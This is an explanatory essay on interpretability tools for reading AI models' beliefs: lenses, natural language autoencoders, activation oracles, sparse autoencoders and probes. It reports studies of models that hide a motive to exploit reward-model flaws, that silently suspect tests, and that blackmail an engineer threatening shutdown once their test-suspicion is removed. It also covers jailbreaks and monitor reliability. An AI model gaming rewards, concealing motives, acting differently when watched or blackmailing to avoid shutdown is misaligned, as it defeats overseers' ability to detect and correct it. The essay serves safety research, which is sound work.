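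The swap often fails. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, it succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It mostly failed when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The swap changed which country Claude was answering about but not what Claude took to be true of either country, and all the facts Claude gave about China were correct.

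Another experiment comes closer to changing a belief. Claude read a passage in Spanish that never named its language, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read the question.

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
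| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the language switches partway (a French sentence has been inserted) | Yes | Yes |

The first four answers fit the false claim that the passage is in French, and the last two don't. Results were similar for eight passages. Claude would be an in-between case on Schwitzgebel's account, because it had some of the dispositions of a reader who thinks the text is French but lacked others. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in every task, including those the swap didn't affect, so a word can appear in the readout without the model using it for that task.

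The small share of variation in the J-space also affected answers more than the rest did. The researchers built a direction for each unspoken step without using the lens, and only 10% to 15% of each direction's variation lay inside the J-space. Swapping that part alone changed 61% of answers, while swapping the remainder changed 28%, or only 6% when they held the J-space readings for the concept fixed.

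### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token, except those for words Claude was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, judged whether sentences were grammatical and found answers in a passage. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero under the heaviest version of this removal. It also did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at analogies, translation, summaries and sonnets. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps, presumably because the text held the intermediate results.

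Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this division to the one between adjusting your posture and planning where to shop. The researchers count one-step factual recall among the tasks that can bypass the J-space, so Claude might complete "The Golden Gate Bridge is in" without anything useful appearing in the lens readout. But the same intervention damaged Claude's answers to trivia questions that weren't multiple choice, so some recall does seem to depend on the J-space. Even so, a fact's absence from the readout is poor evidence that the model lacks it.

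### Words without a sentence

The lens is a fixed calculation, not a text generator, so it can't make up a story, but it can still mislead. It ranks every token in the vocabulary, so some token always comes first, and Gurnee and colleagues report that some readouts make no sense to them. Each direction also belongs to a single token, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and a person has to combine them.

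A more serious problem for identifying beliefs is that the readout is a list of words, without the relations between them. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" don't specify that spiders have eight legs. In one experiment, the researchers told Claude not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied the sentence about the painting. The lens showed "bridge" and also "damn". Across 40 concepts, "damn" appeared on 82% of such trials and words for failure on 93%, compared with 30% and 17% in the version of the model before chat training. A reader could combine these words into "I have failed to stop thinking about the bridge", but the lens doesn't show that sentence. The researchers say the words could instead be a reaction to the instruction.

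Some of the words the lens shows seem to mark whether a model accepts a claim. When an automated auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results about Anthropic, the lens showed "fake", "false" and "fraud" over them, and Claude's reply ignored the results. This is the lens's strongest evidence that a model rejects something, but it doesn't show which claims in the results Claude rejected.

Anthropic invited outside comment on the work, including from the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory behind it. In that theory, the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they and their colleagues call the finding a landmark, but suspect that 25 active words may be facets of one "state of mind" rather than 25 separate contents. Later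 tests support this suspicion, since only about six unrelated words from a list stayed in the J-space together.

The main results don't seem to be specific to Claude. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports an independent replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, but adds that some of the evidence is ambiguous and could have other explanations. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, also reproduces a small example on an open model. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that the J-lens directions of language and vision models have roughly the same arrangement once one set is rotated to match the other. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small models have a comparable J-space.

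### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works on the same principle as a sparse autoencoder, with written text in place of the list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with copies of the model they want to read. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation where it would normally receive a word's embedding, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces

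loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the description and AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which it writes several descriptions of the same activation and training favours those that lead to smaller errors.

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the NLA's loss divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and the NLA's loss is 0.2, the fraction is 0.75. Their NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

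The loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even to be in English, and some early runs produced garbled text while their scores rose. The team therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at given points in a text, and first trained both copies on its summaries. This kept the descriptions readable, but it also trained the verbalizer on a preconception of what a model's thoughts sound like. To check whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, the team paraphrased them, reordered them and translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with the altered versions.

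### What the descriptions get right and wrong

Training made the descriptions more informative by all five of the team's tests, such as whether one can infer a user's occupation from them, though accuracy on one test rose only from 83% to 86%. The descriptions still often included invented details. For a text about Korea's Joseon dynasty, the NLA identified the subject correctly but named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Claims were more often true when they concerned general themes rather than details, and when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

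Descriptions of a model's activations can help researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one such conversation, descriptions of its activations kept referring to Russian well before the reply, and before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian answer. The team suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. The descriptions fit the explanation that Claude falsely believed the user's first language was Russian, but they also fit the explanation that it was just preparing to write in Russian.

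Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one apparent belief by changing it. A system prompt stated that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The team took the NLA's description of the activation at the end of the reward rule, changed "reward" to "penalty", rebuilt activations from both versions and steered the model along the difference. The model then gave odd answers much more often. The edit didn't insert the answer, so it seems to have changed how Claude represented the rule. This is the best evidence so far that a description can capture a proposition that guides output. But the behaviour was brittle, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. The experiment is also a better test of the reconstructor than of the verbalizer, since someone who knew the rule could have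 written both versions by hand.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that successfully rebuilding an activation from a description shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. Suppose the reconstructor has to tell apart activations produced by texts about the Golden Gate Bridge, tax law and baking. The description "The text places the Golden Gate Bridge in Oakland" would identify the right activation even if the text places the bridge in San Francisco.

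*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured the effect of false claims in descriptions. Given a description, a surrogate model picked the matching activation out of 40 with 95.0% accuracy. When the experimenters falsified one claim in the description, accuracy was 94.9%. The false claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, while a description of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees. The false claim had little effect because it moved the rebuilt activation almost at right angles to the existing error. If that error has length 1 and the move has length 0.05, the new error is √(1² + 0.05²), or about 1.001, so training does little to correct the claim.

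This objection matters more for belief than for most other uses of NLAs. An investigator looking for topics can tolerate a wrong detail, but whether the model believes the bridge is in San Francisco or Oakland is that kind of detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, on average, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking a single claim.

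Tests on open models support the same conclusion. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that a publicly released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B reconstructs activations from the gist of its descriptions, whether or not the individual claims are right. In an artificial setting where the truth was known exactly, verbalizers and reconstructors trained together also developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that standard training on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models made descriptions more useful but also added unsupported details. In the Claude models, by contrast, the rate of false claims had stayed roughly flat.

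Both problems may be partly fixable. The same study of confabulation proposes a version that models the whole range of activations compatible with a description, which curbed the growth in unsupported details. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) extends the method to use activations from several layers and tokens, and reduces the number of false claims. Mossing also worked on the original method. The tests included whether an NLA could reveal that a hint had misled a model. On some tests, performance improved early in training but got worse with long training.

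### An audit for a hidden motive

NLAs have one clear practical success. The team used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 quirks of reward models, such as a fondness for chocolate in recipes. Reward models are the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. Further training taught Haiku to act on most of these quirks and to hide why. An AI agent then investigated Haiku, and succeeded if it found that Haiku knew it was exploiting flaws in its scoring.

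In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents that couldn't search the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs tended to reveal single quirks, such as the chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. Most investigations with an NLA still failed. Agents that could search the documents from the first stage of training did well without an NLA.

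The winning agents may not have learned the secret from the model's activations. The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it had already been trained on the same invented documents. An activation about a chocolate recipe might have been enough to prompt it to mention the Oxford study, even if the activation contained nothing about scoring. The distinction hardly matters to an auditor, who discovers the secret either way, but it is very important for finding out what the model was representing at that moment.

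The Jacobian lens, which has no verbalizer, provides some independent support. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a model with the same hidden aim and found "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words at the start of its replies, even to "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the aim. The activations therefore probably contained both concepts, though the two words alone don't express the claim that reward models have exploitable biases.

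### Did Claude believe it was being tested?

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer after reading emails revealing that the engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined and gave no hint of suspicion, but an NLA description of its activations read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." The researchers call this unverbalised evaluation awareness. It is an unusually interesting candidate for a belief because it has propositional content ("this is a test"), concerns the model's own situation and doesn't appear in the output.

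To measure Claude's awareness of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of its responses and had another model check the description of each one. If any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test or benchmark, they counted the transcript as showing awareness. This happened in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. In the destructive-actions test, Claude never said it suspected a test.

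The 26% is the share of transcripts counted as aware, not the probability Claude gave to being tested. A transcript counts if the description of any one token in 50 mentions a test, so small errors add up. If each description had a 0.5% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 22% of transcripts would count as aware. The low rate in ordinary conversations makes random error an unlikely explanation, but the absolute numbers mean little. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than Claude stated it openly.

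No one can check the descriptions against Claude's true belief, so the team changed the circumstances in three ways and looked for the expected response.

- **Tests compared with real use:** The NLA measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, Claude never said that it was being tested.
- **Steering:** On all six evaluations in the main experiment, pushing Claude's activations towards a direction for being tested raised the measure, and pushing them away lowered it.
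- **Realism:** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound like ordinary requests, turning an exam question in chemistry, for example, into a message from someone in a laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

The steering result suggests that the verbalizer isn't the only source of the suspicion of a test. The verbalizer is a copy of Claude and can recognise typical safety tests, so it might detect the blackmail story in an activation and add the suspicion itself. If that were the whole explanation, the measure shouldn't have fallen when the researchers gave Claude the same task but steered it away from the idea of a test.

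None of the three checks distinguishes believing that one is being tested from representing the concept of a test. A benchmark question resembles other benchmark questions, steering adds or removes the concept directly, and rewriting a prompt removes the features that make it look like an exam. Some of the descriptions that counted as aware, such as "Consistent with swebench task format", classify a text but don't describe Claude's situation. Two of the 50 ordinary coding sessions in the comparison also counted as aware, but both were conversations about designing evaluations, which would involve the concept of a test even if Claude didn't believe it was being tested.

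An investigator could test the difference by comparing a larger set of such cases, in which Claude helps a user build a safety test, with disguised tests that never mention testing. A measure of Claude's belief that it is being tested should be low when it is helping to build a test and high in the disguised tests.

Gurnee and colleagues got a different kind of evidence by changing the supposed belief and observing what Claude did. In the blackmail test, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the share of responses in which Claude said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 in 180 to 13 in 180. Some of Claude's reasoning now treated the shutdown as real.

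This partly meets the use criterion, since the change affected a decision as well as a statement, and in the direction expected if the model had stopped believing it was in a test. The effect was small, as Claude still refused in 93% of cases, usually on ethical grounds. The evidence also comes from another model, and mostly from a case where Claude normally voices its suspicion. Nobody has yet done the same experiment on the silent cases in Opus 4.6. If removing the representation changed behaviour there, it would be much stronger evidence that the model held a belief it didn't report.

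### Activation oracles

An activation oracle lets an investigator ask about a subject instead of waiting for it to come up, as they must with an NLA. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer plain-English questions about them. Its training includes questions whose answers the researchers know from the original text, and predicting the text around an activation. In their main illustration, a model trained to play Taboo must get the user to guess "tree" without using the word. From that model's activations, the oracle identifies both the goal and the secret word. The researchers found that oracles could handle tasks far from their training, and that more varied training data improved them.

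Researchers can ask an oracle about a specific proposition, such as whether the model takes the user to be a doctor, so it is the most direct of the three methods. But the oracle can also guess an answer from the question itself. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles, rewording a question could shift scores by 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, confidently invented an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. They find such errors harder to spot than an NLA's, because the invented answer fits the question.

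A negative answer isn't dependable either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that fine-tuning has left unable to report particular concepts, even when those concepts are present in an activation. Oracles' answers also come with no measure of confidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating confidence for four oracles that had to find a secret word. If an investigator can list the possible answers, having the oracle score each one works best. For free text, the best guide was how often twenty sampled answers agreed. Agreement shows how reliable an answer is likely to be, but not whether the model being read uses the information.

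The most serious problem in reading beliefs is what *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. An oracle may reconstruct the words around an activation and then answer from those words alone. Suppose the activation comes from the end of "The Golden Gate Bridge is in", and an investigator asks the oracle where the model thinks the bridge is. The oracle is usually a fine-tuned copy of the same model, so it can recover the sentence and answer "San Francisco" from its own weights. The answer would be correct even if the activation contained no information about the location.

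One way to find out would be to give the two models different beliefs. An investigator could train one copy on documents that place the bridge in Oakland, then read its activations with an oracle built from the original, using a prompt that doesn't mention Oakland. The answer "Oakland" could only have come from the activations, while "San Francisco" would probably have come from the oracle's own training.

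## What current methods cannot decode

When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet about London, it could list all the boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary, which had about 12 million features in use. This comparison is useful because it checks what a method found against something the model was shown to know. Such comparisons are much harder to make for beliefs, which limits every method of reading them.

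### Concepts without a feature

To search for a concept, the researchers gave Claude a phrase that named it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features that were most active on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any of the explanations specifically identified the concept. This method misses features ranked sixth or lower, so the true coverage of the boroughs may be somewhat higher than 60%.

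The more often a concept occurred in text, the more likely it was to have a feature. The researchers checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Often mentioned elements almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones did not. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature was roughly the same in every category, slightly below one divided by the number of features in use.

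| Features in the dictionary | Share that were dead | Features in use | Even chance of a feature at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | One mention per million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | One mention per 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | One mention per 12 million tokens |

Making the dictionary 32 times larger let it cover concepts only about 11 times rarer, because so many of the extra features were dead, meaning they never activated during a test on 10 million tokens. Some of them may just represent rare concepts. A feature for something that appears once in 100 million tokens would stay inactive throughout that test about 90% of the time.

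Templeton and colleagues think they are quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even at the one layer they studied. With their methods, finding the features in every layer would take much more computing power than training Claude did. They also suspect that the model spreads some features over several layers, so a dictionary for one layer would capture only part of them.

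It is unclear whether a dictionary misses a concept because the concept was rare in the dictionary's training text or because it was rare in Claude's. The two texts were very similar, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. If the dictionary's text matters, an investigator could find the missing boroughs by training a new dictionary on text about London. But the investigator would need to know which subject was missing, and someone looking for a belief nobody suspects doesn't know that.

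### The unexplained part of the activations

A dictionary could explain far more than 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations and still miss something important, because variance measures the size of each part of an activation, not how much it matters. Suppose an activation is (2, 0.5), where the first number represents the topic of a statement and the second represents whether the model takes the statement to be false. A dictionary with a feature only for the topic reconstructs (2, 0), which captures 94% of the activation's squared length but loses the information about truth.

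Another way to judge the loss is to replace the activations with their reconstruction and measure how well the model still predicts text. In a comment on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that putting one of the best SAEs of the time into a single layer usually made a model predict no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a computation through several layers requires an SAE at each, which could worsen the predictions further.

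The damage looks small on the usual scale because even a small reduction in prediction error takes a large increase in computing power. For example, if each tenfold increase in computing power lowered a model's error by 0.2, an SAE that raised the error from 2.0 to 2.4 would undo a hundredfold increase, although a chart starting at zero would show only a modest rise. Bushnaq's figures come from extrapolating such a trend. Neel Nanda agreed with the general point in his reply but noted that the right trend for a given model is usually hard to find. The estimate is therefore rough, and it concerns SAEs that are now two years old.

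*The Beauty of Something Grown*, an October 2026 newsletter, quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic as saying that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", which even better tools could not decode. Nobody has shown this. The unexplained part could contain rare features, curved concepts that straight directions fit badly, noise, or some of each, and we can't tell which from its size.

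### When a plain probe does better

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAE features, despite forming an incomplete dictionary, were still the best available for practical work. The task, which matters for safety, was to detect from a model's activations whether a user's request has a harmful purpose. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that probes built on SAE features did worse than linear probes trained directly on the activations.

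The team designed the comparison to favour SAEs, testing the probes on new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training. A plain probe can learn accidental patterns in its training examples. For instance, if most of the harmful requests in those examples were long, the probe might learn to detect length and then fail on short ones. According to *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on the work, the team expected a probe restricted to a few meaningful features to be less prone to this. However, the plain probes performed nearly perfectly.

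An SAE computes its features from the activation, so the features can't contain information that the activation lacks. They could help only by making that information easier to learn from, and on this task that benefit did not outweigh whatever the encoder discarded.

Later work reached a similar conclusion on more datasets. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 conference paper, tested SAEs under conditions that make concepts hard to detect, where they might be expected to help most. SAE probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. Simple alternatives also did about as well as SAEs at spotting faulty data and accidental patterns. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team adds that better reconstruction may not make an SAE more useful, although designers of SAEs have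 mostly tried to improve reconstruction.

Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the answer, disputes how far these results apply. In an article about detecting personal data for the Japanese company Rakuten, it argues that most earlier evaluations used well-defined tasks with clean labels, and test data that closely resembled the training data. Real applications are messier, it says, so the evaluations may have underestimated SAEs. This objection is reasonable for some of the evidence, but weaker for DeepMind's test, which used new jailbreaks so that the test data would differ from the training data.

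SAEs can still help find beliefs, because a dictionary can reveal concepts that nobody thought to probe for. But the comparisons show that information can be easy to read from the activations and still be hard to recover through a dictionary. An investigator who finds no signs of deception among SAE features might have detected them with a simple probe on the activations.

### Checking a belief reader

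DeepMind's team could score its probes because it knew which requests were harmful. To score a method that reads beliefs, researchers need an independent way to know what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have this for the most important cases.

A model deceives someone only if it tries to make them believe something false, so labeling a reply as deceptive makes a claim about what the model believed. Researchers usually ask the model a question in a neutral setting, pressure it to give a different answer, and label the new answer a lie. This assumes that the model's belief stayed the same when the setting changed.

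Suppose 100 replies contradict what a model said earlier, and a lie detector flags 60 of them. If all 100 were lies, the detector missed 40. If only those 60 were lies, and the new setting had changed the model's belief in the other 40 cases, the detector made no mistakes. Its output is the same either way, so measuring its accuracy requires independent knowledge of what the model believed.

Role-play is one reason the labels can be wrong. In a prompt from MASK, a test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who guards classified documents and wants to hide a possible breach. When the president asked whether the documents were secure, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, which MASK would count as dishonest. But Gemini also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. Writing a character who lies isn't lying to the reader, so a detector that did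 not flag this answer may have been working correctly.

To look for further signs that models treat such prompts as fiction, Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job each prompt's author probably had. It very often guessed a researcher in AI or AI safety for the MASK prompts, but rarely for prompts from real applications. The question itself may have made Gemini suspicious, so its answers don't show how it interpreted the situation while answering the president.

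In other cases, the prompt may change the belief itself. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, it kept claiming to be Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself correctly. Obedience to the system prompt doesn't explain the difference well, because telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the first prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, a detector would be wrong to classify "I am Qwen" as a lie.

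This conclusion infers a belief from behaviour, which is the weakness the paper describes. A model that persistently lied about its identity would also be hard to talk out of its claim. Smith and colleagues can accept this more easily than most because they take an interpretationist view of belief. For a representationalist, the Qwen experiment leaves open whether the model holds the belief.

Researchers have tried to get around the problem by controlling or observing the belief in advance.

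- **Implanting it.** Training on synthetic documents doesn't always make a chosen belief take hold, so someone still has to check whether the model believes the fact, using the methods that were in question.
- **Reading the model's written reasoning.** A model that writes down a plan to mislead the user supplies a fairly clear label. But a detector tested only on such cases may just be responding to words about deception, and could miss a model that deceives without writing its plan down.
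- **Watching what it does.** A person who says the safe is empty and then guards it all night has given the game away. In an ordinary chat, a model's only actions are further statements, and when two of them conflict, neither is obviously the sincere one. Models that use software tools offer more to go on, though their actions are often open to several explanations.

An action reveals a belief only to someone who knows the goal behind it. Observers can safely assume that a dog wants food, but they can't make an equally safe assumption about what a language model wants, if it wants anything.

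The argument is weaker for some beliefs than for others. Smith and colleagues accept that asking a model the same question in several wordings is often enough to find out what it believes, provided it isn't trying to hide the answer. Researchers can therefore check a belief-reading method on ordinary facts about cities or chemistry. They need the method most in cases of lies and flattery, where they can't check it in the same way and have to trust it. This is why the truth probes' poor results on flattery were so hard to interpret.

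### When a search finds nothing

If an investigator looks for a model's belief and finds nothing, the method may have missed it. How likely this is depends on the method's hit rate, the chance that it finds a representation when the model has one. Suppose the investigator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model has a certain representation, and that the method never reports one that isn't there.

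| Hit rate | Chance that the model has the representation after a failed search |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 5% | 49% |

The 60% in the second row is the share of London boroughs with a feature. At that rate, a failed search is moderate evidence that the concept is absent. It is hardly any evidence if the hit rate is 5%, which seems plausible for concepts much rarer than a London borough.

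The model may also represent something that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A search of the dictionary for "New York City" would find nothing, though the reconstructed activation would contain the information.

A belief may have no internal state to find until a question requires it. A pocket calculator reliably gives 2,491 as the product of 47 and 53, but it computes the number on request and doesn't store that fact. A model's implicit belief that the Golden Gate Bridge is not in Nebraska could work the same way. Failing to find it in the weights might count against the belief for a representationalist, but not for a dispositionalist or an interpretationist.

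A failed search is more informative if the investigator has first tested the method on similar facts that the model certainly has. If the method finds the locations of 48 out of 50 other bridges, then its failure to find the Golden Gate Bridge's location needs explaining. This test works for ordinary facts, which the model will state when asked, but not for beliefs the model conceals, because nobody has known examples from which to calculate the hit rate.

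### Why nobody can list a model's standing beliefs

Even a method that decoded activations perfectly would not list everything a model believes, because activations reflect only what is relevant to the current text. While a model converts a recipe from cups to grams, its activations presumably contain nothing about the year the Golden Gate Bridge opened, so the method would correctly find no belief about it in use.

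Researchers cannot run a model on every possible prompt because there are too many. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, and a computer that ran a billion every second would get through about 3 × 10¹⁶ in a year. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, and an investigator would choose sensible ones. But people choose prompts about subjects that occur to them, so the resulting list of beliefs would mostly contain ones they had already thought to check.

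Running the model on a large sample of ordinary text avoids this bias but tends to miss anything rare. If a subject comes up once in a billion tokens, a sample of 10 million has about a 1% chance of including it. Even a text that mentions the subject may not reveal a particular fact the model has stored about it. For example, a model can process a story about a couple who meet on the Golden Gate Bridge without retrieving the date the bridge opened.

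A prompt can also supply the belief it was meant to reveal. The question "Did the Golden Gate Bridge open in 1937?" puts the date into the activations whether or not the model had stored it. Asking "When did it open?" avoids that problem, but the model might work out the answer from other stored facts instead of recalling it, and the activations could look the same in either case. No prompt is completely neutral, because even a plain question to a chatbot leads it to answer as its assistant character.

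In practice, most methods of interpreting a model's weights also depend on prompts. In parameter decomposition, researchers estimate how much each piece of a weight matrix matters by running the model on sample texts. They can see which words a neuron promotes from its weights alone, but to find out when it does so, they usually collect passages that activate it. If a piece of the network matters only for a subject missing from the sample, it will appear to do nothing.

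Investigators can still test one proposition at a time. They can pick a claim, put it to the model in many wordings and settings, read the activations, and alter them to see whether the answers change. This can give a good answer about whether the model believes that the bridge is in San Francisco, but it can't reveal everything the model believes. People couldn't write a complete list of their own beliefs either, and we don't conclude that they have none. The limit matters more for models because developers want to find dangerous beliefs before they have any reason to suspect them.

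### How the laboratories responded

DeepMind's results with harmful requests, and other work from around the same time, led its interpretability team to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority. On December 1, 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up its ambition of reverse-engineering whole models in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It now tries to solve specific problems that stand in the way of making advanced AI safe, chooses those that suit its skills, and measures its progress by experiment.

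Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. For most of its history, it had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and explaining how those parts interact. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that the team had moved substantially towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research, including new ways to describe a model's thinking at levels other than that of its smallest parts.

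The first reasons Lindsey gives concern urgency more than the failure of the old programme. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and developers want to know why. The change of direction is therefore only weak evidence that a full decomposition is impossible. DeepMind's change is somewhat stronger evidence against SAEs in particular, because disappointing results contributed to it.

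The narrower aims avoid some of the difficulties of reading beliefs. An investigation into why a model attacked a server starts from a known event and a known prompt, so it doesn't require a list of everything the model believes. Lindsey writes that such cases often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a state active at that moment. Investigators can also test an explanation by altering that state, rerunning the model and checking whether it still attacks.

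Monitoring is harder to check. A monitor for unspoken misalignment will almost never flag anything, and developers will want to take the lack of flags as reassurance. How much it should reassure them depends on the share of misaligned thinking the monitor catches. To estimate that share, Anthropic needs examples of misaligned thinking that it found without using the monitor.
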